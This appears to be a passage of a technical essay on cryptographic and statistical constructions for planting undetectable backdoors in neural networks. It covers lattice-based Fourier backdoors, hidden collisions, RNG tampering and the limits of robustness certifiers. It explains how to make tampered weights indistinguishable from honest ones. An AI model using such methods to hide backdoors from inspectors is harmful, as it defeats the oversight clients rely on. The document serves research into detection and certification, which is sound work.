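The usual statistical tools fail because the pancakes barely change the quantities those tools measure. Spectral methods, which some backdoor detectors use, look for directions in which the data vary unusually much or unusually little. But when pancakes are half a standard deviation apart, their variance differs from that of an unbroken bell curve by less than 10⁻³¹. The backdoor's pancakes are closer together, so the difference is even smaller. Averages of other low powers of the data also barely change, for the same reason.

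*Statistical query* algorithms, a broader class, use the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs from 2017 and 2019 that such algorithms need superpolynomial effort on closely related problems. The lattice reduction remains stronger evidence because these proofs cover only that class.

An inspector with unlimited time could still find the direction *s* by testing every direction on a fine grid. Anyone can check a candidate for *s* by computing its inner products with the weight vectors and seeing whether they cluster around half-integers. A polynomial number of weight vectors is enough to make the pattern unmistakable.

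### The theorem

The shift described so far changes every coordinate of the input. To change fewer coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues build the pancakes in a smaller number of dimensions *k*, place those *k* coordinates at random among the input's *d* coordinates, and fill the remaining places with weights drawn from an ordinary normal distribution. The key then has at most *k* nonzero coordinates and length 2√*k*. For any constant *c*, *k* can be about *d*^(1/*c*).

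They prove that for every data distribution and every such *c*, this procedure gives a white-box undetectable backdoor for the random Fourier features algorithm. Adding the key to an input turns it into a trigger.

For an input with a million coordinates and *c* = 3, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. If a typical coordinate has size 1, the whole input has length 1,000, and the shift is 2% of that. However, the secret direction now lies in only 100 dimensions. The theorem still holds because it concerns what happens as *d* grows, but at any given input size, a sparser key gives an inspector an easier lattice problem. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes a direct reduction from LWE to CLWE with a sparse secret. In that reduction, γ grows as √(*k* log *d*), and so does the length of the corresponding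 shift.

The backdoor is provably undetectable by any efficient algorithm if CLWE is hard. Suppose someone receives *m* vectors without knowing whether they are honest normal vectors or pancakes. She uses them as the hidden layer, draws the phases, and trains the output weights on the data. The result is exactly what the honest algorithm produces if the vectors are honest, and the backdoored network if they are pancakes. An efficient detector for backdoored networks would therefore let her determine which vectors she received, contradicting the hardness of CLWE.

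The other half of the proof must show that the key works even though the pancakes have some thickness. Suppose there are 10,000 units and every inner product with the key is within a millionth of a half-integer. Each cosine then becomes its negative, with an error of at most 2π × 10⁻⁶. If the squares of the output weights add up to 1, these errors change the weighted sum by at most 100 times that amount, or about 0.0006. The classification flips whenever the original sum is further from zero than that.

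The key might not flip the classification of an input too close to the boundary, so the theorem assumes that after training, every valid input has a margin of at least one over a polynomial in *m*. Goldwasser and colleagues call this assumption ironic because inputs near the boundary are the easiest to push across it without a backdoor. If only some inputs have this margin, the key is still guaranteed to work on those.

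Digital signatures play no part in any of this. The white-box guarantee rests entirely on the pancakes.

### Tampering with the random number generator

Many earlier backdoors work by corrupting the training data, which can leave traces that spectral methods can detect. A trainer can instead hide a backdoor in the random numbers, even if the client chooses the data and the algorithm and demands a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran that algorithm on that data. The trainer can still supply a valid proof, unless the proof must also cover where the random numbers came from.

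Cryptographers have met this problem before. In 1997, Adam Young and Moti Yung described how to use cryptography to plant backdoors in cryptographic systems. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out a possible backdoor in Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST had standardised. Like backdoored random numbers used for training, Dual EC's output looks random to everyone except the person who holds a secret about how the generator works.

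### The ReLU version

An appendix to the 2022 paper applies the idea to rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The honest procedure draws weights from a normal distribution, averages the units' outputs, and answers 1 if the average exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The threshold is the only number it fits to the data. The dishonest trainer draws weights that vary more in one secret direction, which involves only a small share of the coordinates. Detecting such a direction is a form of *sparse principal component analysis*. Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input spreads out the values entering the units, which raises their average output above the threshold. The key can therefore change −1 to 1 but not the reverse. The argument that the backdoor is undetectable assumes the *planted clique* conjecture. The conjecture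 concerns random graphs on *n* points in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. It holds that no efficient algorithm can tell such a graph from one in which every pair among *k* secretly chosen points is also joined, if *k* is much smaller than √*n*. Unlike the lattice assumption, this one is about typical instances rather than the worst case.

### One layer, no further training, one leak

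Both white-box constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer, and in both the backdoor is in weights that training never changes. In most modern networks, gradient descent adjusts the random starting weights in every layer.

Such training could not expose the backdoor. If the starting weights are indistinguishable from honest ones, then whatever an efficient public procedure makes from them is also indistinguishable from what it would make from honest ones. But the training could easily break the backdoor. With a key of length 20, moving a unit's weights by 0.0125 in the key's direction changes their inner product with the key by 0.25. The shift then turns that unit by a quarter or three quarters of a turn instead of half a turn, and the cosine no longer reverses. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive gradient descent, as the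 signature-based one usually does.

Anyone who sees one trigger and the input it came from also learns the key, so a customer of Snoogle can sell it to others. She can also use the key to prove that Snoogle cheated, although no efficient inspector could detect the backdoor without it. She computes the inner product of each unit's weights with the key and checks that every result is close to a half-integer. In an honest network, the inner product of a unit's weights with a fixed vector of length 20 falls within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time, so the chance that this happens for all of 100 units is below 10⁻¹⁶⁹.

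### What the key is worth

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an attacker without the key to the Fourier construction can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn in a footnote.

The footnote gives no proof, but a rough calculation makes the claim plausible. If an attacker changes one coordinate of an input by 1, the correlation between the old features and the new ones is exp(−2π²*r*²) with *r* = 1, or about three in a billion. The weighted sum is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, unless training happened to fit the network at the new point as well. The attacker can run the network to see whether the answer has flipped and, if not, try another coordinate. Her change has length 1 and affects one coordinate, while the key's shift has length 2√*k* and affects *k* coordinates.

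Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that the key's shift is far smaller than a natural adversarial example, whose size they gave as about √*d*. That figure comes from general results about classifiers, which show that a random input very probably lies within a distance of order √*d* from the boundary. It is an upper limit, and a particular network's boundary can be much closer. Goldwasser and colleagues also cited evidence that networks with random hidden layers may resist adversarial attacks better than fully trained ones, but acknowledged that these networks are not immune.

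The ReLU version has a similar problem. In a wide ReLU network, the average output is at least about 0.4 times the length of the input, so anyone can push the output over the threshold by adding a long enough vector to the input. If the variance in the secret direction is 1 + θ instead of 1, the key's owner can use a vector that is shorter by a factor of about √(1 + θ). This advantage stays bounded as the dimension grows, because θ does.

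The honest network is just as fragile as the tampered one. This weakens the construction as an argument against robustness certificates, because a correct certifier would have to reject both.

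## Can a backdoor be hidden from an inspector with unlimited computing power?

An inspector with unlimited computing power could detect every white-box undetectable backdoor described above, because only the difficulty of some computation hides them. In work accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues showed how to backdoor a class of deep networks in a way that even this inspector cannot reliably detect.

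The key lets its holder change every coordinate of an input while leaving the output almost unchanged. Researchers call such pairs of inputs *collisions* or *invariance-based* adversarial examples. They can harm systems that compare inputs by comparing a network's outputs, for instance to recognise a known image. The key does not let its holder choose the output, so Snoogle could not use it to turn a refused loan into an approved one.

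### The three constraints

The networks have the form *F*(*x*) = *g*(*Ax*). The first layer multiplies an input *x* of *n* numbers by a matrix *A*, which gives *m* numbers, and *g* stands for all later layers. The theorem requires three things:

- *A* has far fewer rows than columns. The honest trainer draws its entries independently from the standard normal distribution and never adjusts them.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some positive numbers *a* and *b*, *a*‖*u* − *v*‖ ≤ ‖*g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*)‖ ≤ *b*‖*u* − *v*‖ for all *u* and *v*. The ratio *b*/*a* is the *distortion*.
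- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression is a standard way to shrink data. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, it approximately preserves all distances within any set of points fixed before the matrix is drawn, as long as the set is at most exponentially large in *m*. A test set is easily small enough, so testing will not find a collision, but the set of all possible inputs is far too large for the lemma to cover.

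The trainer may adjust the later layers freely as long as the distortion stays bounded. This limit rules out the ordinary ReLU, which maps all negative numbers to zero, but permits the "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies them by a small factor such as 0.01. It also rules out later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, which excludes most ordinary classifiers.

Without the third constraint, collisions would be easy to find. A matrix with more columns than rows maps some nonzero vectors exactly to zero, and anyone can find one by solving linear equations. Adding that vector to an input leaves the output unchanged. If inputs had to be whole numbers but could be arbitrarily large, an attacker could scale the vector up by a huge factor and round it, and the rounding error would be tiny compared with the distance between the two inputs.

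### What the key does

Suppose a network's first layer has four inputs, one output, and the weights 0.93, 0.41, −1.22 and 0.11. Adding 1 to each of the first three inputs and subtracting 1 from the fourth changes the output by only 0.93 + 0.41 − 1.22 − 0.11 = 0.01. Counting a change and its reverse as one, there are seven other ways to change every input by 1, and they change the output by between 0.23 and 2.67.

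The backdoor key *z* is a pattern of *n* such signs, and the trigger for an input *x* is *x* + *z*. Because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, the same key works for every input if *Az* is close to zero.

Suppose the first layer compresses *n* = 10,000 inputs to *m* = 100 outputs. A random pattern of signs typically changes each output by about √*n* = 100. The key changes each output by at most κ√*n*, where κ is about 2^(−*n*/*m*) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is at most about 10⁻²⁸.

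Changing each pixel of an image by one grey level is invisible, and a user would want the output to stay the same. If the range of pixel values leaves room, the key holder can add 50*z* instead. The picture then looks noisy, but each output of the first layer still changes by less than 10⁻²⁶. Because the noise pattern is random, the key cannot make a picture of a boot match a picture of a shirt.

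### Backdoor strength

The backdoor's strength is the ratio δ₁/δ₀ introduced earlier. It compares the collisions that the key guarantees with a limit that efficient attackers cannot beat without the key, even with two inputs that differ by only 1 in a single coordinate.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0 and up to a constant factor, the strength is at least

2^(*n*/*m*) / ( √*n* · *m*^(1/2 + ε) · *b*/*a* ).

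With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √*n* and √*m* leaves about 10²⁷, before accounting for the distortion, the constant and the small factor *m*^ε. A leaky ReLU with a factor of 0.01 can shrink some distances a hundred times more than others, so the distortion from ten such layers can lower the guarantee to about 10⁷, even if every later weight matrix preserves distances perfectly.

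### Why the tampered matrix looks random

The trainer first picks *z* at random, then draws each row of *A* from the normal distribution restricted to rows whose inner product with *z* is at most κ√*n* in absolute value. She cannot draw *A* honestly and then search for *z*, because that search is the hard problem that protects the key.

Although *z* is random, the resulting matrix does not have exactly the honest distribution. A pattern of signs is a *solution* of *A* if it meets this bound for every row, and *N*(*A*) is the number of solutions. A matrix with more solutions could have come from more keys. The dishonest procedure therefore multiplies the honest probability density of each matrix by *N*(*A*) divided by the average number of solutions.

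For example, suppose there are only four possible matrices, with 1, 2, 2 and 3 solutions, and the honest procedure produces them equally often. The dishonest procedure produces them with probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, so the total variation distance is 1/8. If the matrices had 99, 100, 100 and 101 solutions, the distance would be only 1/400. The backdoor is well hidden if nearly all matrices have nearly the same number of solutions.

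There are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, and when κ is small, each meets the bound for a given row with probability about 0.8κ. The average number of solutions is therefore about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ, which is about 10²⁰ for 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs and κ = 2⁻⁹⁹.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that *N* is rarely far from its average by comparing the average of *N*² with the square of the average of *N*. Since *N*² counts pairs of solutions, the two would be equal if whether one pattern is a solution were independent of whether another is. But if two patterns have correlation ρ and one is a solution, the other is more likely to be one too, by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−*m*/2), or roughly 1 + *m*ρ²/2. For randomly chosen patterns, ρ² averages 1/*n*, so the typical excess is about *m*/(2*n*), or 0.005 in the example. The dependence is much stronger between very similar patterns, but such pairs are so rare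 that they add only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the logarithm of the ratio of these two averages. This bound is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1, and the inequalities with κ = 2⁻⁹⁹ give a distance of at most about 0.13. Both trainers build the later layers by the same procedure, so those layers cannot make the two distributions easier to distinguish. If a coin toss decides which trainer supplies the network, even an inspector with unlimited time identifies the right one in at most 57% of cases.

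### Small, but not negligible

The bound is nearly tight because a simple test comes close to it. A row with almost no component along *z* has a sum of squares about 1 smaller, on average, than that of an honest row. In the example, the squares of all the weights in an honest first layer add up to 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. The average for a backdoored layer is about 999,900. An inspector who flags a network whenever the sum falls below the midpoint between these averages has an advantage of about 0.03.

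This advantage shrinks only as √(*m*/*n*), so it is not negligible. For √(*m*/*n*) to be one in a million, the first layer would need 10¹² inputs per output. An inspector who receives 2,000 independently drawn first layers from one trainer can use the same test to identify the trainer's procedure about 94% of the time.

The construction therefore fails the 2022 definition, which the Fourier backdoor meets, even though unlimited time barely helps an inspector here.

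### The same collisions in clean networks

An inspector with unlimited time could list all 10²⁰ or so solutions of a tampered matrix, including the trainer's key. But an honest matrix typically has about as many solutions, and nothing distinguishes the key from the others, so this inspector can't treat finding a collision as evidence of tampering.

Clean networks of this kind therefore contain many collisions as extreme as the one the dishonest trainer uses. Her advantage is that she knows one of them. Anyone trying to repair the tampered network, or to certify that it has no collisions, would have to deal with a weakness that the clean network has too.

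The proof must also show that the tampering does not make collisions easier for other people to find. A small total variation distance does not guarantee this, because even at a distance of 0.1, an attacker might succeed on 10% of tampered networks and never on clean ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio computed above. It guarantees that an attacker who succeeds with probability *p* on tampered networks succeeds with probability close to *p*² or more on clean ones. Since *p*² is non-negligible whenever *p* is, collisions that are hard to find in clean networks are also hard to find in tampered ones.

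### Why collisions are hard to find

The bounds on the later layers prevent them from shrinking distances much, so if two different inputs have nearly the same final output, their first-layer outputs must also be close. The difference between the inputs is then a nonzero vector of bounded integers that the matrix *A* maps almost to zero.

When the first layer has only one output, finding such a vector of signs means dividing *n* random numbers into two groups with almost equal sums. The best division has a difference of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm that Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982 repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. It achieves about 2^(−*c* log² *n*) for some constant *c*, which is far larger than 2⁻ⁿ when *n* is large, and no known efficient algorithm does substantially better.

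The gap for matrices with many rows is similar. Solutions exist down to κ of about 2^(−*n*/*m*), but the best efficient algorithm, by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, reaches only about √(*m*/*n*). In the example, these values are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0.1. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that efficient algorithms cannot do much better if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. An efficient algorithm that reached (*m*/*n*)^(1/2 + ε), for any constant ε > 0, would yield an efficient algorithm for approximating those problems to within a polynomial factor.

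The reduction starts with an arbitrary lattice, described by a set of long basis vectors. It draws random normal vectors long enough that their positions relative to the nearest lattice points are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice. These positions become the columns of a matrix that reveals nothing about the lattice and looks like any other random instance. Suppose an algorithm can give each column a plus or minus sign so that the columns sum to nearly zero. The same signed sum of the original random vectors then lies close to a lattice point, and a small correction turns it into a lattice vector shorter than those in the basis. Repeating this produces shorter and shorter vectors.

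In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied vectors whose entries can be any whole number from −*B* to *B*. They gave evidence that the wider range improves the solutions efficient algorithms can find by a factor of only about *B*, even though much better solutions exist.

The assumption is as safe as the one behind the Fourier backdoor, and in one respect weaker. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof requires only that lattice problems be hard for ordinary computers, and only in the version that asks for short vectors instead of a yes-or-no answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also assume that LWE is hard.

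### Proving who trained a network

A trainer could use the same secret to prove that a network is hers. She reveals *z*, and anyone can run the network on the all-zero input and on *z* to check that the outputs are nearly the same. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. Nobody else could have computed such a *z* efficiently from the finished network, so whoever produces it presumably helped sample the first layer or got the secret from someone who did.

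Once *z* is public, anyone can repeat the demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues propose to solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it. The trainer would still have a working backdoor. A client who obtained *z* could use the same check as evidence that a trainer had broken a promise not to plant a backdoor.

### The experiments

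As a proof of concept, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture, because a classifier with ten outputs would violate the second constraint. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer to leave room for a scaled-up key. They could bring the embeddings of a picture and its trigger orders of magnitude closer together than those of two pictures in the same category.

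The theorem does not cover a backdoor this strong in a network this small. For 784 inputs and 256 outputs, 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 8 and √(*nm*) is 448, and dividing the first by the second gives a guaranteed strength far below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance for the network they trained.

They also tested how well three efficient algorithms find collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs. The first changes only the input whose column of weights is shortest. The other two, Cool and KernelRound, come from the 2025 work on bounded whole numbers. Cool handles the columns one after another, and KernelRound rounds an exact real-valued solution to a pattern of signs. Each algorithm had 100 attempts. The table gives the length of *Az* for the planted key and for the best vector each algorithm found.

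| Outputs *m* | Planted key | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹. It is between 2 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁸ when measured against Cool, the best of the three.

These keys, too, are far stronger than the statistical guarantee allows. An honest matrix with 100 columns and ten rows has no solutions with κ below about 0.001, so it almost certainly has none as good as the planted key, and an inspector with unlimited time would notice the difference. If the lengths in the table have been divided by √*n*, as their size suggests, the best key an honest matrix contains would score about 0.002 with ten outputs, roughly a tenth of Cool's result. With 20 or 30 outputs, it would have no clear advantage over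 Cool. The large provable advantage appears only when the first layer compresses much more heavily.

A key can also be too strong to stay hidden from efficient algorithms. LLL, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the planted key if κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 3⅓ inputs per output, LLL failed when κ was at least 10^(−*m*/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices, though it can also run in exact arithmetic, which avoids these errors. They report no tests of BKZ, a stronger method of the same family.

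They checked the rows of a backdoored matrix with a standard normality test and found nothing suspicious. This is weak evidence, because the test looks only at the shape of the distribution of each row's entries, which one secret direction among 100 hardly affects. They suggest that efficient inspectors may be unable to detect even these very strong keys, but leave the question open.

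## What do these results rule out for proofs about a network?

Suppose a client wants a proof of some property that clean networks have and backdoored ones lack. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient algorithm can certify this property for more than a negligible share of clean networks without also certifying backdoored ones. This result assumes that clean networks have the property, but in some of the constructions above, they lack it too.

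### How a certifier becomes a detector

Consider an efficient certifier that reads a network's full description and either certifies a property or declines. Let *p* be the probability that it certifies a clean network, and *s* the probability that it certifies a backdoored one. An inspector can turn it into a detector by raising the alarm whenever it declines. The alarm then sounds with probability 1 − *s* on backdoored networks and 1 − *p* on clean ones, so the inspector's advantage is at least *p* − *s*. If no efficient inspector has an advantage above δ, then

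*p* − *s* ≤ δ.

If backdoored networks always lack the property, a sound certifier never certifies one, so *s* = 0 and *p* is at most δ. For a white-box undetectable backdoor, δ is negligible, so the certifier certifies almost no clean networks.

Suppose there were a sound certifier with *p* = 0.7. Given 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, it would certify about 350 of the clean ones and none of the backdoored ones. Someone who called the certified networks clean and the rest backdoored would be right about 850 times in 1,000, so the backdoor would be detectable.

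Tolerating false certificates does not help. A certifier that certifies 70% of clean networks must also certify 70% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference. If 100 of the 1,000 networks on a market have backdoors, the certifier would certify about 630 of the 900 clean networks and 70 of the backdoored ones. A tenth of the certified networks would have backdoors, the same share as before certification, so the client would learn nothing from the certificate. Tests on honestly trained networks would not expose the problem, because every certificate issued in those tests could be correct.

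When the two training procedures are close in total variation distance, δ is that distance, and the inequality also holds for certifiers with unlimited time. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer outputs, the distance is at most about 0.13, so a sound certifier could certify at most about 13% of clean networks. A certifier that certifies 70% of clean networks would have to certify at least 57% of backdoored ones. In the client's market, where 10% of networks have backdoors, the share among certified networks would be 8.3% at best.

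### Robustness at one input

The obvious property to certify is robustness, the absence of adversarial examples, but no classifier that uses both of its labels can be robust everywhere. If we move in small steps between two inputs with different labels, the label has to change at some step, and the inputs just before and after that step are close together but have different labels. Goldwasser and colleagues make a related point, and use models with graded outputs when they want a guarantee for every input. Other researchers allow a classifier to answer "don't know" when an input is unclear.

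The certifier argument applies even to robustness at a single ordinary input *x*₀, such as a particular loan application. A network is robust at *x*₀ if every input within distance γ of *x*₀ gets the same label. If the backdoor key works at *x*₀ and triggers lie within γ of it, no backdoored network is robust there. The argument therefore rules out efficient certification at *x*₀, provided that clean networks are robust there.

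### Do clean networks have the property?

A trainer can add the signature-based backdoor to any classifier, including one that is robust at *x*₀, so the premise holds. But this backdoor is only black-box undetectable, so the conclusion covers only certifiers that query the network without reading its weights. Such certifiers would fail even without cryptography. If an input has a million bits, about 5 × 10¹¹ other inputs differ from it in two bits. If just one of these had a changed label, a certifier that makes a million queries would almost certainly miss it.

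A certifier that reads the weights can do better. Each layer stretches distances by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits how fast the output can change. If the output at *x*₀ is 0.6 and the product is 2, no change to the input shorter than 0.3 can bring the output down to zero. This certifier is sound for all networks. It has to decline every network with a signature-based backdoor, because a small change to the input reverses the output, but it can certify clean networks that stretch distances only a little.

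The premise holds for obfuscated networks even if the certifier may read everything. Suppose an honest firm obfuscates a network whose output changes by at most twice the largest change in any input coordinate. With 20 binary digits per coordinate, error bounds proved by Kalavasis and colleagues imply that rounding adds less than 0.0001 to the change in output. So if no input coordinate changes by more than 0.001, the clean network's output changes by less than 0.0021. In a backdoored network, an input change of the same size can move the output from 0.2 to about 0.9.

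If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient sound certifier must decline to certify almost every honestly obfuscated network, however smooth the original was. The calculation with stretch factors fails here because circuits that work on binary digits need steep steps, which make the product of the factors enormous whether or not the network has a backdoor.

Robustness is the wrong property to certify when trying to rule out a backdoor from the Fourier construction. Clean networks are probably as fragile as backdoored ones, as explained earlier, so a sound certifier would have to refuse to certify either, even if lattice problems were easy.

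Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their backdoor works even when a trainer fits the output weights of such a network with a method that guarantees a robust linear classifier. The guarantee covers small changes to the features, but the key makes a large change to the features through a small change to the input. With 10,000 units, the features of an input form a vector of length about 71, and the key sends this vector to its exact opposite, about 141 away.

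The certifier argument does apply to a narrower property of Fourier networks, that no shift up to the key's length reverses every unit. A sufficiently wide clean network almost certainly has this property, and a backdoored one lacks it. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient sound certifier can prove that a network has this property for more than a negligible share of clean networks.

In the statistical construction, the backdoor produces collisions instead of flipped labels, so the property to certify is that the first layer has no collision as extreme as the key's. Most clean networks also have such collisions, so a sound certifier has to decline to certify them.

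When the clean and backdoored training procedures are statistically close, no property of the weights can hold for nearly all clean networks and fail for nearly all backdoored ones. A certifier with unlimited time could check such a property and tell the two kinds of network apart, which the inequality rules out. When the backdoor is only computationally hidden, a property can hold for every clean network and fail for every backdoored one, and the only difficulty is proving that a given network has it.

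Bogdanov and colleagues write in their introduction that a hidden advantage for the trainer would make it impossible to certify that such networks are robust. This is right for their construction, but mainly because the networks are not robust in the relevant sense, no matter who trains them. No proof about the weights alone can show whether the trainer knows a collision.

### The claimed roadblock

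Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness". They consider a training algorithm that always returns perfectly robust classifiers. If this algorithm can be undetectably backdoored, some classifiers have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from the robust ones. They add that the reasoning applies to any robust learning algorithm developed in the future.

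The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the robust algorithm has an undetectable backdoor. The signature-based construction can add a backdoor to any algorithm, but guarantees that it is undetectable only to inspectors who cannot read the weights. The two white-box constructions from 2022 concern networks that are not robust to begin with. The 2022 paper therefore has no example of a robust algorithm with a backdoor that is undetectable to certifiers that read the weights, as practical verifiers do. Kalavasis and colleagues provided one in 2024, for firms that obfuscate their networks.

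The roadblock also cannot affect every robust training algorithm. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a series of papers on training methods that guarantee robustness by limiting how much networks stretch distances. Suppose a training procedure always returns networks whose stretch factors multiply to at most 2 and whose output at *x*₀ is at least 0.6. The certifier described above certifies all of them for changes shorter than 0.3. By the inequality, it also detects every backdoor with triggers less than 0.3 from *x*₀, with an advantage of 1, so no such backdoor can be white-box undetectable for this procedure.

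A proof that a network's output never changes too fast does not rule out the collisions of the statistical construction, because the output may still change too slowly. The construction itself requires later layers that stretch distances only a little.

### Quiet planting

*Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) studies a problem that has the same gap between truth and proof but no dishonest trainer. The problem starts with a symmetric table *W* of random numbers, which can be read as recording how well each pair among *n* people gets along. A split into two teams is a vector *x* whose entries are 1/√*n* for one team and −1/√*n* for the other. Its score, *x*ᵀ*Wx*, is high when people who get along are on the same team.

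For large *n*, with the usual scaling of *W*, the best split scores about 1.526. If a widely believed conjecture from statistical physics holds, an efficient algorithm can find a split that scores almost as much. Proving that no split scores more than a given bound is much harder. Computing the largest eigenvalue of *W* proves a bound of about 2. Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no efficient certifier can reliably prove any fixed bound below 2, although the true maximum is far lower.

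Bandeira and colleagues use the certifier argument again. They construct tables in which some split scores nearly 2, but which seem indistinguishable from ordinary random tables. A certifier that could prove that no split of an ordinary table scores that high would have to decline the altered tables, and so would tell the two kinds apart. To hide the high-scoring split, they rotate a random table's leading eigenvectors towards it and leave the eigenvalues unchanged. Simply adding the split to the table would raise its largest eigenvalue, which is easy to notice. Researchers call this kind of construction *quiet planting*.

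The evidence is a calculation showing that no low-degree polynomial in the data can separate the two kinds of table. In this kind of setting, such calculations usually predict correctly what efficient algorithms can do, but they are weaker evidence than a reduction from lattice problems. The teaching notes *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (2025) still list this construction as the state of the art. According to the notes, nobody understands a natural alternative, which draws random tables conditioned on the best split having a given score.

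Random logical formulas behave similarly. In a formula with many random clauses of three variables each, a random assignment satisfies about 7/8 of the clauses, and no assignment does noticeably better. Yet there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can prove even that no assignment satisfies every clause, unless the formula has far more than *n*^(3/2) clauses for *n* variables.

For neural networks, an adversarial attack corresponds to finding a good split. It shows that an attacker can change the output by at least some amount, while a verifier tries to prove that no attacker can change it by more than some other amount. If the best attacks fail and the verifier also fails to certify the network, the network may be robust in a way that no efficient method can prove, so the failure to certify is not evidence of a backdoor. Results about random tables don't show whether ordinary training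 produces such networks.

### Proofs that exist but are hard to find

A certifier has to find its own proof, while a proof checker has the easier task of checking one that somebody else can supply. The argument about certifiers does not apply to proof checkers, because an inspector who has a checker but no proofs cannot use it to detect backdoors.

In the statistical construction, a network usually has extreme collisions, and when it does, no one can supply a valid proof that it has none.

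An honest firm can obfuscate a network and still show that it is robust, if it has a proof that the original circuit is robust. It can hand over this proof, the original circuit and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. Anyone can then rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the delivered network. Because obfuscation never changes a circuit's behaviour, the proof also applies to the delivered network, apart from the small rounding errors. A dishonest firm cannot do the same, since a false claim has no valid proof. Handing over the original circuit would defeat the purpose of obfuscating it, but a zero-knowledge proof could avoid the disclosure with more computation.

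All this assumes that the original circuit has a short proof, which it may not. One nearby input with a different label is enough to prove that a network is *not* robust at *x*₀, but a proof of robustness must show that no such input exists. If each of the 784 pixels in a picture may change by at most one grey level, there are 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, inputs to consider. Checking every one would be a valid proof, but it would take far too long to carry out.

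Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. If every robust network had a short proof of robustness, NP would therefore equal coNP, meaning that whenever the "yes" answers to a question have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists doubt this, so some robust networks probably have no short proof of robustness.

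NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks and leaves open whether a certifier could succeed on almost all the networks that people train. The backdoor theorems are stronger in this respect because they show that, for particular training procedures, a sound and efficient certifier fails on almost every network.

Some lattice problems have short proofs for both answers, even though no known efficient algorithm solves them. One such problem is to decide whether a point in *n* dimensions is within a given distance of a lattice or at least *c*√*n* times that distance away, where *c* is a constant. A nearby lattice point proves that the answer is "close". Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in *Lattice Problems in NP ∩ coNP* that "far" has a short proof too. According to *Improving the Constant in the Aharonov–Regev Theorem* (2026), their argument works for *c* = 100.

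The proof that a point is far from the lattice is a list of vectors from the *dual lattice*, the set of vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. If the point were close to the lattice, its inner products with short dual vectors would mostly be close to whole numbers. The checker confirms that the listed vectors belong to the dual lattice, that they are short enough overall, and that their inner products with the point are spread out rather than clustered near whole numbers.

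This theorem does not directly give proofs about networks, because the reductions behind the backdoors turn lattice problems into networks, not the reverse. But a similar idea works for the Fourier backdoor. In the earlier example with three units, the inner products of the weights with the key were 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Any way of adding and subtracting these three numbers gives a result at least 0.5 away from zero. The same holds for any odd number of units, because adding and subtracting an odd number of half-integers always gives another half-integer.

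Suppose someone gives each weight vector a plus or minus sign so that the signed sum *v* is nearly zero. For any shift *s*, the signed sum of the inner products is ⟨*v*, *s*⟩, and |⟨*v*, *s*⟩| is at most ‖*v*‖ · ‖*s*‖. If this bound is clearly below 1/2, *s* cannot reverse every unit. The list of signs therefore proves that the network has no key up to a certain length, and checking it takes only addition.

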